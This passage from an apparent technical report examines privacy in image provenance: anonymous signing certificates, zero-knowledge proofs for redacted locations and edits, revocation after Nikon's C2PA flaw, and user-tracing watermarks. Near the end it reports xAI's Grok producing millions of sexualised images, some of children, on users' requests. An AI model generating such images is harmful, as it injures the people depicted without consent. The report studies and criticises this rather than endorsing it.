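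4. The camera app signs one picture with the key and does not use it again.
5. The phone adds a trusted timestamp from its own protected clock, even if it has no connection.

Google's certificate authority does not ask users to sign in, because an account would create a record linking them to their certificates. It only needs to verify that the request comes from a genuine app on a secure phone. Google also prohibits the authority from logging IP addresses or other information that could link a certificate to a user.

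According to Lynch and Hanna, single-use keys make it "cryptographically impossible" to link two pictures, and neither Google nor anyone else can use the records to link pictures to each other or to their owner. Outsiders cannot link the certificates because the keys have nothing in common, which anyone can confirm by comparing two pictures. But Google's servers receive every request for a certificate, so Google could link them if it broke its own logging policy, and outsiders cannot check whether it follows that policy. A government could also order Google to start recording where the requests come from. Paquin therefore classes single-use certificates as unlinkable for readers but not for the issuer.

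A phone that can sign pictures offline presumably fetches some certificates in advance. If it fetches 20 at once, Google's server could tell at that moment that all 20 belong to the same phone. A timestamp key that belonged to only one phone would also link that phone's pictures. Lynch and Hanna explain the single-use rule for the keys that sign pictures, but not for those that sign timestamps.

Making timestamps on the phone has a privacy benefit. WITNESS points out that software usually contacts outside servers for timestamps and certificate checks, leaving a record of when and where someone signed a particular file. A Pixel does not have to contact a timestamp server when its owner takes a picture.

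The design makes only the certificate anonymous. The record still shows that a Pixel took the picture, and the certificate includes the product's security rating, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains. The file may also contain coordinates, and an editing program may add a name. A single-use certificate would not help the documentary filmmaker in another WITNESS scenario, who anonymously sends out a clip of managers confronting workers, unaware that her editing program attaches her account details to every export by default.

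A Pixel does not solve the affiliation problem either. Its certificate shows that a genuine camera app signed the picture, but not whether the owner works for Reuters or for a government that Reuters is investigating.

### Signing as one of a group

A group signature proves that a member of a group signed, without revealing which member. The agency, acting as the group's manager, gives each of its 200 photographers a different secret key and publishes a single public key for the group. Readers check any member's signature against that public key. *Privacy in Content-Oriented Networking* (2012) notes that the signature does not get longer as the group grows.

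In most such schemes, the manager can "open" a signature, which means identifying the member who made it. This is useful if a member signs fakes, but it gives the agency the knowledge it wanted to avoid.

A ring signature has no manager. The photographer takes her 199 colleagues' public keys from a published list and combines them with her own secret key. The resulting signature proves that the owner of one of the 200 keys signed, but nobody can tell from it which one. Her colleagues do not have to take part or even know about it. The drawback is that a classic ring signature grows in proportion to the number of keys. If each key added 64 bytes, a ring of 200 would need about 13 kilobytes, which is small compared with a photograph, but a ring of 10,000 would need 640 kilobytes.

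The agency might not have to issue special keys, because Cloudflare's *zkp-ecdsa* (2021), a free software library, works with a standard type of key that phones and cameras already use. The library can prove that someone holds a signature made with one of many keys on a list.

A newer scheme called BBS combines the advantages of both. The agency signs a credential containing several facts about the photographer, such as her name, role and employer. One signature of constant size covers all of them, according to a presentation hosted by NIST (2023), the US standards institute. For each picture, she derives a new proof that reveals only her employer. Not even the agency can link the proofs to each other or to the credential. Paquin has built a prototype that ties such a proof to the hash of a C2PA file, so that nobody can move the proof to another picture.

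C2PA software would reject all of these signatures today, because C2PA's validation rules require it to reject any claim whose signature algorithm is not on the approved list. The photographer could put a BBS proof in the separate identity assertion that CAWG defines, but the outer signature would still need an ordinary certificate. Reusing that certificate would link her pictures and undo the benefit of the proof.

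Combining a single-use certificate with a BBS proof would avoid this. A phone like the Pixel could make the outer signature with the certificate, while the proof, placed in the identity assertion, showed that the photographer belongs to the agency. Paquin's earlier draft suggests a similar workaround. C2PA's core standard would stay unchanged, but CAWG's specification and readers' software would have to support BBS credentials. Google could still recognise the outer certificate if it kept records, but the agency could not. A government trying to identify the photographer would have to compel Google, which may not know her name. This combination seems the most realistic way to let her prove her affiliation anonymously soon.

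### Proving that a valid certificate exists

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden value has a certain property without revealing anything else about it. Paquin's second prototype uses this method. In the agency's case, the hidden value would be the photographer's certificate, and the method would work in five steps.

1. The agency's certification authority gives each photographer an ordinary certificate.
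2. The photographer signs her picture as usual, producing a standard C2PA file.
3. Her software generates a proof of three statements: nobody has changed the picture since she signed it, her certificate is valid at the time of the proof, and it comes from a trusted authority.
4. The software replaces the signature and certificate with the proof, and she publishes only this version.
5. A reader's software checks the proof against the picture and the agency's public certificate.

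The proof hides the certificate's serial number, public key and validity period, and the authority's signature on it. The agency knows which 200 people hold certificates but cannot tell which of them made the proof. The photographer can also hide the agency by proving that its authority belongs to a trusted group. This would help if the agency had only three photographers, because its name alone would nearly identify her.

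She has to generate the proof before she sends the picture anywhere. If the agency receives the original file, it also receives her certificate. It will also know who she is if she uploads the picture through her staff account. As with redaction, the original on her phone can still identify her.

Paquin considers the method very promising because photographers can keep their existing keys and certificates. The signing step complies with the current standard, but existing software cannot verify the anonymised file because it uses a non-standard algorithm and a custom assertion. Generating the proof also takes computing power, though this is becoming less of an obstacle. According to the minutes in W3C's *CCG Weekly* (2025), two Google researchers presented a proof system in April 2025 that works with the same standard type of signature and is efficient enough for phones.

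Software developers have a related problem. Users want to know that a program's owner signed it, but the owner may not want to publish an email address. In *Speranza* (2023), the certificate contains a commitment, a sealed value that hides the owner's identity. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the certificate and the program's public ownership record contain commitments to the same identity. The authority that issues the certificate still learns who the owner is, so this method would hide the photographer's identity from readers but not from an agency that issued its own certificates.

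### Revoking a key that nobody can trace

The main objection to hiding signers is that it also hides people who abuse their keys. Revoking an ordinary certificate stops its owner from using it to pass off more fakes, at least where software checks for revocation, but revoking a single-use certificate affects only one picture. The same phone may have signed 50 other fakes, and nobody can tell which ones they are.

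Nikon added C2PA to its Z6 III camera in an update released on 27 August 2025, and had to revoke certificates within weeks. Users requested a certificate through Nikon's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and loaded it onto the camera. Adam Horshack, a photographer, used a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. He later used it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, which he had converted into Nikon's raw file format.

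Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. In an email to registered users, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon warned that the records on their existing pictures were no longer proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost their evidence just as Horshack did.

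The revocation did not fully work. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's service. Online checking tools also accepted the pictures because they did not look for revoked certificates by default. When someone forced the check, Horshack's pictures failed it, as they should. (Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November, but PetaPixel reported the failed checks in September.)

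This case supports the objection less than it seems to. Nikon could email the users because it could link certificates to accounts, but it did not need to know who had abused the flaw, because every Z6 III with the update had the flaw. A company with anonymous users could also have revoked all its certificates. Under C2PA's rules, software should also check the certificates of the authorities above the signer, so revoking one authority's certificate could invalidate millions of single-use certificates at once. In Nikon's case the checking failed, and knowing every user's name would not have fixed that.

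The objection is much stronger when only one person cheats, because revoking everything would punish thousands of honest people for that person's fakes. There are several partial answers.

The issuer can refuse to issue new certificates. Google's authority sees how recent a phone's security updates are each time the phone requests a certificate, so it could refuse phones that lack the fix for a known flaw. Once a refused phone has used up the certificates it already holds, this stops further fakes without identifying anyone. This check would not have stopped Horshack at first, because he used a genuine camera with Nikon's latest software.

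Certificates can also expire quickly. *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* (Housley, 2024) defines a way for an authority to indicate that it will not publish revocation information for a certificate. This option has become more useful as short-lived certificates spread. If a certificate lasts a day, someone who steals its key can use it for at most a day. But under C2PA's rules, a trusted timestamp keeps a signature valid after its certificate expires, so the signatures on any fakes made that day would remain valid.

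Alternatively, the agency could use a group signature and divide the power to identify signers among five press freedom groups in different countries. Any three of them would have to cooperate to identify an abuser. A single government would find it hard to compel three of them. The photographer would have to trust that no three would act together against her, and that they would agree on what counts as abuse.

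The agency could also recognise a repeat offender without learning a name. Kalos and Bernstein (2025), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, describe a version of BBS that lets the party checking the proofs link those from the same person. The agency's upload server would see the same code each time a particular photographer sent a picture, while readers would see nothing that linked the pictures. If one turned out to be fake, the agency could block that code and re-examine everything sent under it. Kalos describes a further extension of BBS in which an issuer signs a secret it never sees. If the codes came from such a secret, the agency could not work out whose they were.

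For an agency whose editors examine every picture before publication, this is probably the best compromise, but it weakens the photographer's protection. The agency would again hold a list of all her pictures, and if only one member was in Khartoum in March and Goma in April, the list would identify her. A photographer facing prison or worse may need full unlinkability, in which case the agency could still withdraw a fake but could not trace it to its maker.

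Single-use certificates also make online revocation checks reveal more about readers, because each certificate belongs to one picture and a query about it identifies that picture. A draft IETF standard, *CBOR Encoded Certificate Revocation Management*, would replace the serial numbers in such queries with hashes. That would hide the number from others who see the query, but the authority could still recognise the hash of a number it had issued. Downloading a revocation list would avoid the query, but revoking a phone that had signed 5,000 pictures would require 5,000 entries, and the issuer would have to know which certificates the phone had used.

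## Proving a fact about a hidden field

Redacting a location protects people but also deletes evidence. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) propose that an editor replace the coordinates with a zero-knowledge proof that they lie within a stated distance of a public point. The proofs take less than a second to make, but as published they do not show that the hidden coordinates are the ones the phone signed, so readers must still trust whoever attached the proof. Other researchers can prove that an edited picture comes from a signed original. Their proofs include the signed hash, but they take minutes or hours to make, and the fastest ones need cameras that sign pictures differently.

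### Replacing a location with a proof

Suppose the photographer covering the nurses' strike also takes a portrait of an organiser at home. The newspaper wants to show that the portrait was taken in the right city, but the coordinates would reveal the organiser's address to anyone with the file, including the hospital. With soft redaction, the newspaper could disclose only that the phone was within five kilometres of the city hall. Its software would follow four steps.

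1. It reads the coordinates from the manifest that the phone signed.
2. It generates a proof that the coordinates meet the chosen condition.
3. It deletes the location assertion but leaves that assertion's hash in the phone's claim, as in an ordinary redaction.
4. It attaches the proof as a new assertion in an update manifest.

Formally, the newspaper publishes three things: C, θ and π. C is a commitment, which the software computes from the coordinates V and a random number r. It hides V, and the newspaper cannot later pretend that it contained different coordinates. θ contains the public details of the condition, here the position of the city hall and the distance of five kilometres. π is a proof of the following statement, in which P is the distance test:

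There exist V and r such that C = commit(V, r) and P(V; θ) = true.

The proof shows that whoever made it knew coordinates that match the commitment and lie inside the circle. C2PA has no standard assertion type for such a proof, so Awan and Collomosse store it in a custom one. Readers would need extra software to check it.

### The distance test and its cost

Calculating a distance on a globe requires sines and cosines, which are expensive inside a zero-knowledge proof. The software has to translate the calculation into small equations called constraints, made of additions and multiplications, and more constraints mean more work. Awan and Collomosse avoid calculating the distance itself. They use an intermediate value from the standard haversine formula:

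a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the two points, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in their latitude and longitude. Because a grows with distance, the phone was within a distance R of the city hall if a is no greater than sin²(R/(2E)), where E is the Earth's radius. For five kilometres, this limit is about 0.000000154. A portrait taken three kilometres away gives about 0.000000055, so it passes.

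For the remaining sines and cosines, they use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a curve using only addition and multiplication. A higher degree makes the polynomial more accurate but adds constraints. They tested 20,000 random pairs of points, and 99% of the errors were no larger than the figures in the table.

| Scale | Flat-map formula | Degree 5 | Degree 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City (50 km) | 0.2 m | 36 m | 0.1 m |
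| Region (300 km) | 51 m | 214 m | 0.8 m |
| Country (1,500 km) | 7.8 km | 1.1 km | 6.8 m |
| Continent (8,000 km) | 3,173 km | 7.6 km | 62 m |

Awan and Collomosse chose degree 5 as the best compromise. Its error of 36 metres hardly matters to a reader who wants to know which city a portrait comes from, but for a city or a region, the flat-map formula, which ignores the Earth's curvature, is simpler and more accurate. Degree 5 is worthwhile only at the scale of a country, where the flat map becomes very inaccurate.

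The degree-5 test needs 334 constraints. On a MacBook with an M3 Max chip, making a proof took 0.64 seconds on average over 100 randomly generated manifests, and checking one took 0.222 seconds. Each proof is 768 bytes, much smaller than a typical thumbnail.

These figures are for a proof system called PLONK. In a comparison on a simpler distance test, another system, Groth16, was faster and produced proofs of only 256 bytes, but it needs a new trusted setup for each type of condition. The setup's participants generate secret values and must destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. PLONK needs only one setup for all conditions up to a certain size. A third system, Bulletproofs, needs no trusted setup, but it took about 1.5 seconds to check a proof for even this simpler test.

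### The missing link to the phone's signature

Awan and Collomosse's formal statement ties the hidden coordinates to the commitment C, which the newspaper made. It does not include the hash that the phone signed, so it does not bind the proof to the original assertion, although they argue that the hash in the phone's claim does this.

Suppose a propagandist has a portrait that a phone signed in another country. He deletes the location, invents coordinates next to the city hall, and makes a commitment and a proof for them. The proof is valid because he knows a position within five kilometres of the city hall, which anyone can find on a map. The phone's signature also remains valid because its claim still contains the old hash. The procedure never compares the invented coordinates with that hash.

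To prevent this, the proof would also have to show that the original assertion produces the hash in the phone's claim. C2PA software commonly uses the SHA-256 hash function, which takes more than 20,000 constraints per 64 bytes of data in a typical proof. A circuit with 334 constraints cannot include that calculation.

Readers who trust the newspaper can still rely on the result, because the newspaper signs the update manifest. But for those readers, the newspaper could write "within five kilometres of the city hall" in the manifest and sign that. A zero-knowledge proof is useful mainly for convincing people who do not trust the newspaper, and this one gives them no good reason to believe the result.

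*Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (Ootani, 2026) describes a related problem in apps that unlock digital content for people near a certain place. Someone can reuse a proof for one item to unlock another at the same place, so Ootani calls a bare proof of proximity a "free-floating geometric fact". A forger could similarly copy the portrait's proof and commitment into the record of a different picture. Ootani prevents this reuse by making the item's identity part of the public statement, which added no measurable proving time. For a photograph, the statement could include the hash from the phone's claim. This would stop forgers from copying proofs, but the propagandist could still make a new proof about invented coordinates.

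A better solution is to calculate the phone's hash inside the proof. This should be practical for a location, judging by work on whole pictures. Visconti, Della Monica and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Proofs for Image Transformations*, report that a proof involving the SHA-256 hash of an HD picture took 51 minutes. Such a picture contains about 2.8 million bytes before compression. At the same rate, a location assertion of 640 bytes would take less than a second, although the proof would also have to find the coordinates within the assertion. Alternatively, phones could sign a commitment to the coordinates when they take a picture. Proofs could then refer to that commitment directly, but this would not help with pictures from existing phones.

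In either case the phone must also add salt before signing. Soft redaction makes a deleted location easier to guess from its hash, because a pursuer only has to try positions inside the circle.

Even with a perfect link, the proof would concern only what the phone recorded. A mock-location app or a radio that imitates GPS satellites can give a phone false coordinates, and Ootani notes that a proof about those coordinates is still cryptographically valid. If a phone leaves its GPS data unsigned, as the Pixel 10 Pro did, there is no signed location for a proof to refer to.

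### Three circles around one home

Several proofs about a location can together reveal much more than the little that each reveals alone. The newspaper's proof shows that the organiser's home is within five kilometres of the city hall, an area of about 79 square kilometres.

A magazine that also has the original file then publishes the portrait with its own proof. This proof again uses a distance of five kilometres, but from the football stadium, which is eight kilometres east of the city hall. The home must lie where the two circles overlap, an area of only 8.2 square kilometres.

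Finally, a broadcaster proves that the location is within the same distance of the railway station, which is four kilometres east and seven kilometres north of the city hall. The three circles overlap in an area of about 0.6 square kilometres. The hospital has its employees' addresses, and perhaps only one of the nurses on strike lives in that area. Each publisher hid the home in an area of 79 square kilometres, but together they may have identified it.

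A service that made proofs on request would be even riskier. Awan and Collomosse acknowledge that someone could narrow down the location by submitting a series of guesses. If each guess halves the remaining area, 13 guesses reduce 79 square kilometres to less than a hectare. A refusal also narrows the area, because an honest service will refuse only when the condition is false.

The safest rule is to make one proof for each location. The photographer's software could make it before she sends the file to anyone, and remove the coordinates from the copies she sends. Without them, the magazine and the broadcaster could not make further proofs. If several publishers need the coordinates, they could agree on one fixed circle for each city, since repeating the same statement reveals nothing new.

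The circle should be centred on a landmark that the publisher would use for any picture from the city, not on a point near the home, and its radius should be a round number. A radius of 4.72 kilometres would suggest that the software had chosen the smallest one that worked, which would place the home near the edge of the circle. Even a five-kilometre circle identifies the home if it contains only a single farmhouse.

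### Can outsiders probe a face registry?

Awan and Collomosse use a similar distance test for faces. Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a descriptor, and two pictures of the same person usually produce descriptors that are close together. An actor could register a descriptor, q, along with terms for the use of their likeness. An advertising agency would compute another descriptor, v, from a picture it wants to use. The registry would prove that the distance between q and v is no greater than a threshold R, without revealing q. Secrecy matters because the actor cannot replace their face if someone steals q.

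For this test, the software subtracts each number in one descriptor from the matching number in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and compares the total with R², which requires no sines or cosines. A descriptor with D numbers requires 2D + 23 constraints. With 128 numbers, the proof has 279 constraints and takes just under a second to make. With 512, it has 1,047 constraints and takes about 6.7 seconds. Checking a proof takes roughly a third of a second.

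Awan and Collomosse tested five recognition models on 6,000 pairs of faces, setting R so that each model wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs at the same rate. That rate was 1.2% for the best model, FaceNet, and 10.2% for the worst, AdaFace. All 25 proofs they made were valid. But a 1.2% error rate is high for searching a registry, because a picture of someone who had never registered would match about 120 people in a registry of 10,000. A stricter threshold would reduce these false matches but miss more real ones.

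The statement being proved is weaker here than for locations. It requires only that some descriptor q exists within distance R of v, which is always true because v is at distance zero from itself. The circuit contains no commitment to the face the actor registered, so a dishonest registry could "prove" that any picture shows any of its clients.

An honest registry creates different risks. Anyone with a photograph of a stranger can submit its descriptor, and if a match leads to a name or to licensing terms, the registry works as a face search engine. Actors are already easy to recognise, but a nurse who registered to stop deepfakes would become easier to identify. The registry also receives v, which reveals whose likeness an agency is considering.

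An attacker might even be able to recover the secret descriptor, q, if the registry accepts any list of numbers as v and lets the person asking choose R. By trying different values of R, he can find the exact distance between q and a chosen point in about 22 yes-or-no answers. With 513 such distances he can calculate all 512 numbers in q, much as a phone calculates its position from its distances to satellites. This would take about 11,300 queries, or 21 hours at 6.7 seconds each. Awan and Collomosse consider repeated queries less practical for faces because there are too many possible descriptors to guess, but this attack does not require guessing. A registry could make it much harder by fixing R, limiting queries and computing v itself, although it would then see every picture that agencies submit.

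The same test can protect the fingerprints that help restore lost records. A forger can copy the watermark from a genuine picture onto a fake, so a lookup returns the genuine picture's record. A fingerprint in the record would expose the mismatch, but publishing it could help the forger design a fake that passes. Awan and Collomosse would keep the fingerprint hidden and have the record's signer, or a service acting for the signer, prove that it is close to the fingerprint of the reader's picture.

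They simulated 2,000 such forgeries with 1,000 pictures. A model trained to detect copies, SSCD, caught all of them, while a general image classifier caught only 418. Harmless changes such as compression did not cause false alarms, but the researchers had set the threshold 20% above the largest difference those changes produced in the same test, so harmless changes to new pictures might still cause some. Making a proof took between 2.3 and 6.3 seconds, depending on the model. Every lookup needs a new proof, so the service must always be online, and it receives a fingerprint of each picture that readers check.

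### Proving that a blurred picture comes from a signed one

Other researchers have worked on proofs about the picture itself. If the photographer blurs the nurses' faces in the strike photograph, the new picture no longer matches the hash that her phone signed, so under C2PA readers have to trust the editing program's account of what changed. A zero-knowledge proof could instead show, without revealing the faces, that applying a particular blur to a picture signed by the phone gives exactly this result. These proofs include the calculation of the signed hash, so she could not invent an original as the propagandist invented coordinates.

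*PhotoProof* (2016) introduced the idea with a prototype for pictures only 128 pixels wide. ZK-IMG reached HD size (1,280 by 720 pixels) in 2022, but it used more than 300 GB of memory, according to *VIMz* (Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2025). VerITAS later handled 30 megapixels, about the resolution of a professional camera, on a server with 131 GB of memory.

Newer systems run on laptops. Dziembowski and colleagues save memory by processing a picture row by row. On a mid-range laptop, their system took about nine minutes to prove that an HD picture had been blurred and 68 minutes for a 4K picture, which has nine times as many pixels. The proofs were about 10 KB, and checking one took half a second.

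*Trust Nobody* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2025) divides the picture into tiles and makes a separate proof for each. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) compares this approach with three others on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. Each system had to prove that a signed 33-megapixel picture had been cropped to half its size.

| System | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Proof size | Memory |
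|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | Just under 7 minutes | 63 seconds | 363 MB | 27 GB |
| TilesProof-MT (*Trust Nobody*) | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 129 KB | 3.1 GB |
| VIMz | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB | 9.4 GB |
| VerITAS | Ran out of memory above 4 megapixels | – | – | – |

HyperVerITAS makes proofs fastest, but its proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed original, and a newspaper could hardly send that to every reader. It also supports only cropping and conversion to greyscale so far, so it could not yet prove the blur. VIMz suits publishing better, because the newspaper makes the proof once and thousands of people may check it, but two hours is still too long for breaking news.

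*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes croppable signatures, which are smaller and faster than zero-knowledge proofs but do not support blurring or resizing. They would be enough if the only nurse who needed protection stood at the edge of the picture and could be cropped out.

The times in the table are for a camera that signs a hash designed for such proofs. Greiner and colleagues describe proving the SHA-256 hash of a large picture as "computationally prohibitive". Della Monica and colleagues built a version that works with C2PA's own hashes, but it needed 51 minutes for an HD picture. At that rate, a 30-megapixel picture would take more than a day. Proving the signed hash is therefore practical for a short location field, but not yet for a full-size photograph unless camera makers change what their cameras sign.

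A proof that hides the original picture can still reveal information about it. HyperVerITAS leaves the original's hash and the camera's signature public, and these could link the blurred photograph to a seized phone or to another version of the same picture. VIMz can also hide the signer, much like the proofs about certificates. Greiner and colleagues also found that when a user converts a picture to greyscale, VerITAS publishes the rounding error for each pixel, from which someone may be able to reconstruct the original with high fidelity. HyperVerITAS keeps these errors secret.

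Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two-Level IVC* that all these systems depend on the camera. Given a suitable signature, a correct proof could have linked a cropped copy of Horshack's AI-generated image of a pug to a genuine Nikon.

Video requires far more work, since each second contains dozens of pictures. Making a proof for one minute of HD video has taken about two and a half hours on consumer hardware. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced more efficient ways to bring signed data into a proof and a video format that reduces the work of proving.

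These methods are still research prototypes. Succinct, which offers software for a camera app called ZCAM, already attaches zero-knowledge proofs to unedited photographs. According to its documentation, the proof fails once someone edits the picture, and proofs for edited pictures are future work.

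## Watermarks that trace content to a user

The photographer at the nurses' strike can delete the metadata from her picture, but a good watermark is much harder to remove. If the watermark contains a number identifying her account, that number stays with the picture when it is shared. In small tests, such marks usually lead to the right user, but wrong matches become more likely with millions of users. Someone could also copy a mark onto a picture that the user it identifies never made. A log that the provider keeps briefly and opens only on a court's order would help many victims of abuse just as much, without a tracing code in every picture.

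### System marks and user marks

A system mark shows that a particular AI system made or altered a picture. It is the same for every user of the system, whereas a user mark contains a code that distinguishes one user from another.

That code may be permanent or temporary. An account code is the same in every picture the photographer makes with the editing program, so her pictures can be linked to each other. A session code is a new random number for each visit or each picture, so only the provider's records connect pictures from different sessions.

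The length of a watermark's code determines how many users it can distinguish. One bit has two values, which is enough to flag AI origin. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 accounts and 32 bits about 4.3 billion.

Editing and compression damage some of the bits, so a watermark needs spare ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEMARK*, estimate the surplus with this formula:

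M = k × [1 − H(p)] − log₂ N

Here k is the number of bits in the watermark, p is the share of those bits that the detector misreads, and N is the number of users. H(p) measures the information lost to errors. It is 0 if every bit is read correctly and 1 if half are misread, which is no better than guessing. If M is negative, too little information remains to tell the users apart. Suppose a 100-bit watermark has to distinguish 4.3 billion accounts, which takes 32 bits. With 10% of the bits misread, about 53 bits of information remain, which is more than enough. With 20% misread, only about 28 remain, enough for roughly 230 million accounts.

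Text watermarks can hold much less information. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 US and EU bills and laws, notes that they can typically hold only a few bits.

### From a hidden number to a name

Finding the person behind a picture takes three steps.

1. The detector reads the code.
2. The provider's account table shows which account the code belongs to.
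3. The account's details, such as a phone number or a payment card, lead to a person.

An outsider with the detector may not need the table to identify the photographer if she has published one marked picture under her own name. *SoK* (2024), a review of watermarking research, warns that a user ID in an image would let anyone with access to the detector link an anonymous social media account to its owner.

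A provider can trace users even with a watermark that contains no identifying code. It gives each account its own secret key, tests every key on an output and chooses the best match. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) tested this with nine text watermarks and three image watermarks in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*. With 16 accounts, every method traced at least 96% of outputs correctly. But they allowed each key to match 1% of other accounts' outputs by mistake. At that rate, about 10,000 wrong keys would match any given output on a service with a million accounts, and it is unclear how often the right key would still be the best match.

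### A proposal for social platforms

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena et al., 2026) proposes that every AI image carry a watermark linked to its user, so that investigators can trace harmful posts. Its example is a realistic street scene that is harmless on its own but harmful when posted with the caption "I know your address".

When a user makes an image, the system signs the user's identifier with a private key and hides the result in the pixels. Three of the tested methods hide the whole 1,024-bit signature. Two "spread-spectrum" methods hide only a 32-bit fingerprint of it, as a faint pattern across the image. After someone posts the image, a classifier checks the picture and caption together, and the system reads the mark only if the classifier flags the combination as harmful. Investigators then match the identifier to a person, if necessary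 by comparing usernames, activity patterns and third-party cookies across platforms.

The proposal does not specify who holds the private key or who may run the detector. The key stops outsiders from signing new identifiers, but it does not keep the marks secret. Only a rule in the software therefore limits detection to harmful posts, and anyone with the detector could ignore that rule and read the marks in harmless pictures too.

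The table shows how often the system recovered the mark from 1,100 images after common kinds of damage.

| Method | Slight blur | JPEG compression | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial spread spectrum | 98.3% | 96.8% | 98.7% |
| Wavelet spread spectrum | 98.3% | 77.4% | 98.3% |
| The three full-signature methods | 0% | 0% | 71–100% |

The blur results come from the paper's text, which conflicts with its results table. The table lists 71% to 100% for the full-signature methods after blurring, but the text gives those same figures for undamaged images, so the text is probably right. TrustMark, an existing watermark that Guan and colleagues tested for comparison, survived the blur in only about a third of the images.

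These figures measure how often the detector found a mark it had been set to look for. The researchers did not test whether it could pick the right user out of many, so they report no rate of wrongful attribution. They also did not test the final matching of identifiers to people. Two users can have the same fingerprint by chance, which could cause errors. On a service with 100 million users, about 2% would share a 32-bit fingerprint with somebody else.

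The classifier reached nearly 95% accuracy in validation. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts, a platform that received a million harmless posts a day would read the watermarks in 50,000 of them.

A more basic problem is that the mark identifies whoever made the image, even when the harm comes from the caption, as in the researchers' example. If a stranger downloads the strike photograph and posts it with a threat to one of the nurses, the classifier flags the post and the trace leads to the photographer. The platform's records of who posted the threat would be more useful.

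### When the trace leads to the wrong person

The risk of a chance match grows with the number of users. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a 48-bit code and a detector that needs 44 matching bits. The chance that an unmarked picture matches any user's code is about one in a million with 1,000 users, and would be about 7% with 100 million. Requiring all 48 bits to match would make chance matches rare again, but then a single damaged bit would prevent the picture from being traced.

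Wu and colleagues built a watermark for services that edit pictures with AI. The service marks the picture before the edit, and the detector compares the result with a stored pattern for each user. With 500 users, it identified the right one 87.5% of the time and somebody else the rest of the time. It also identifies a registered user for pictures with no watermark, so the researchers warn that any real service would need a rule for rejecting such pictures.

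Accuracy also depends heavily on the editing software. With 100 users, it fell to between 23% and 43% on ChordEdit, an editor not used in training. Two older watermarks reached at least 95% on unfamiliar editors at a higher resolution. All the test pictures came from the collection used for training, so accuracy on new pictures could be lower.

Forgery is more worrying because the forger can choose the victim. Someone who copied the mark from the photographer's picture onto an abusive image could make her look like its creator. *Reject and Report* (2026) found that one existing scheme accepted up to 46% of one type of forged image. When that scheme rejected a forgery, it gave the same result as for an image without a watermark, so nobody would learn of the attempt to frame a user. The paper proposes a watermark that reports such attempts. According to *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking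 Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026), no leading method protects attribution against both removal and forgery.

Even a correct trace identifies only an account. Someone other than the account's owner may have used it, such as a thief or a teenager who borrowed a parent's phone. A court should treat the watermark as a lead and ask for other evidence, such as the provider's record of the request.

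### The case for tracing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. A new editing feature accepted requests such as "remove her clothes", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were probably sexualised images of women.

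The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it estimated that about three million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children. Some of these images may not show a real person or may have been made with that person's consent, but many were clearly made without consent.

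Supporters of tracing argue that detecting an abusive AI-generated image does little for the person in it. Guan and colleagues point out that a detector can show that AI made a picture but not who asked for it, and that the poster may have deleted their account by the time anyone investigates. They also hope that people will make fewer abusive pictures if they know the pictures can be traced to them.

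*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that commit fraud or break contracts. Monitoring, reputation and preventive limits are useful, but they don't give an injured person somebody to sue. That requires a reliable way to trace the harmful act to a legally responsible person.

The maker's name can matter for safety as well as compensation. Kevin Butler, who studies forums where people share tools for making nude images, sees a strong link between non-consensual intimate images and domestic violence and hopes to help identify perpetrators, according to the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026). A woman who receives such a picture of herself may urgently need to know whether it came from a stranger or her former husband.

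A watermark would add little on X when the user's request is already in a public post. It would help more with Grok's separate app, whose pictures can circulate without an account name. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

Tracing would also miss many of the worst offenders. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites and found that about one in six women in the European Parliament was depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU. The operator of a "nudifier" app has no reason to add a watermark that could identify its customers, and people who run an open-source model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

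Shultz and colleagues therefore focus on prevention. They want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to be required to check whom they serve. Platforms can also remove such images without knowing who made them. The US and the UK now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

### Who else could use the trace

The same code that identifies a harasser can identify a critic. Suppose one of the striking nurses uses an image generator to mock the hospital's director on an anonymous leaflet. The hospital could sue for defamation just to get her name from the provider, then drop the case. She might lose her job even if the suit failed. If she knew the picture was traceable, she might not make it.

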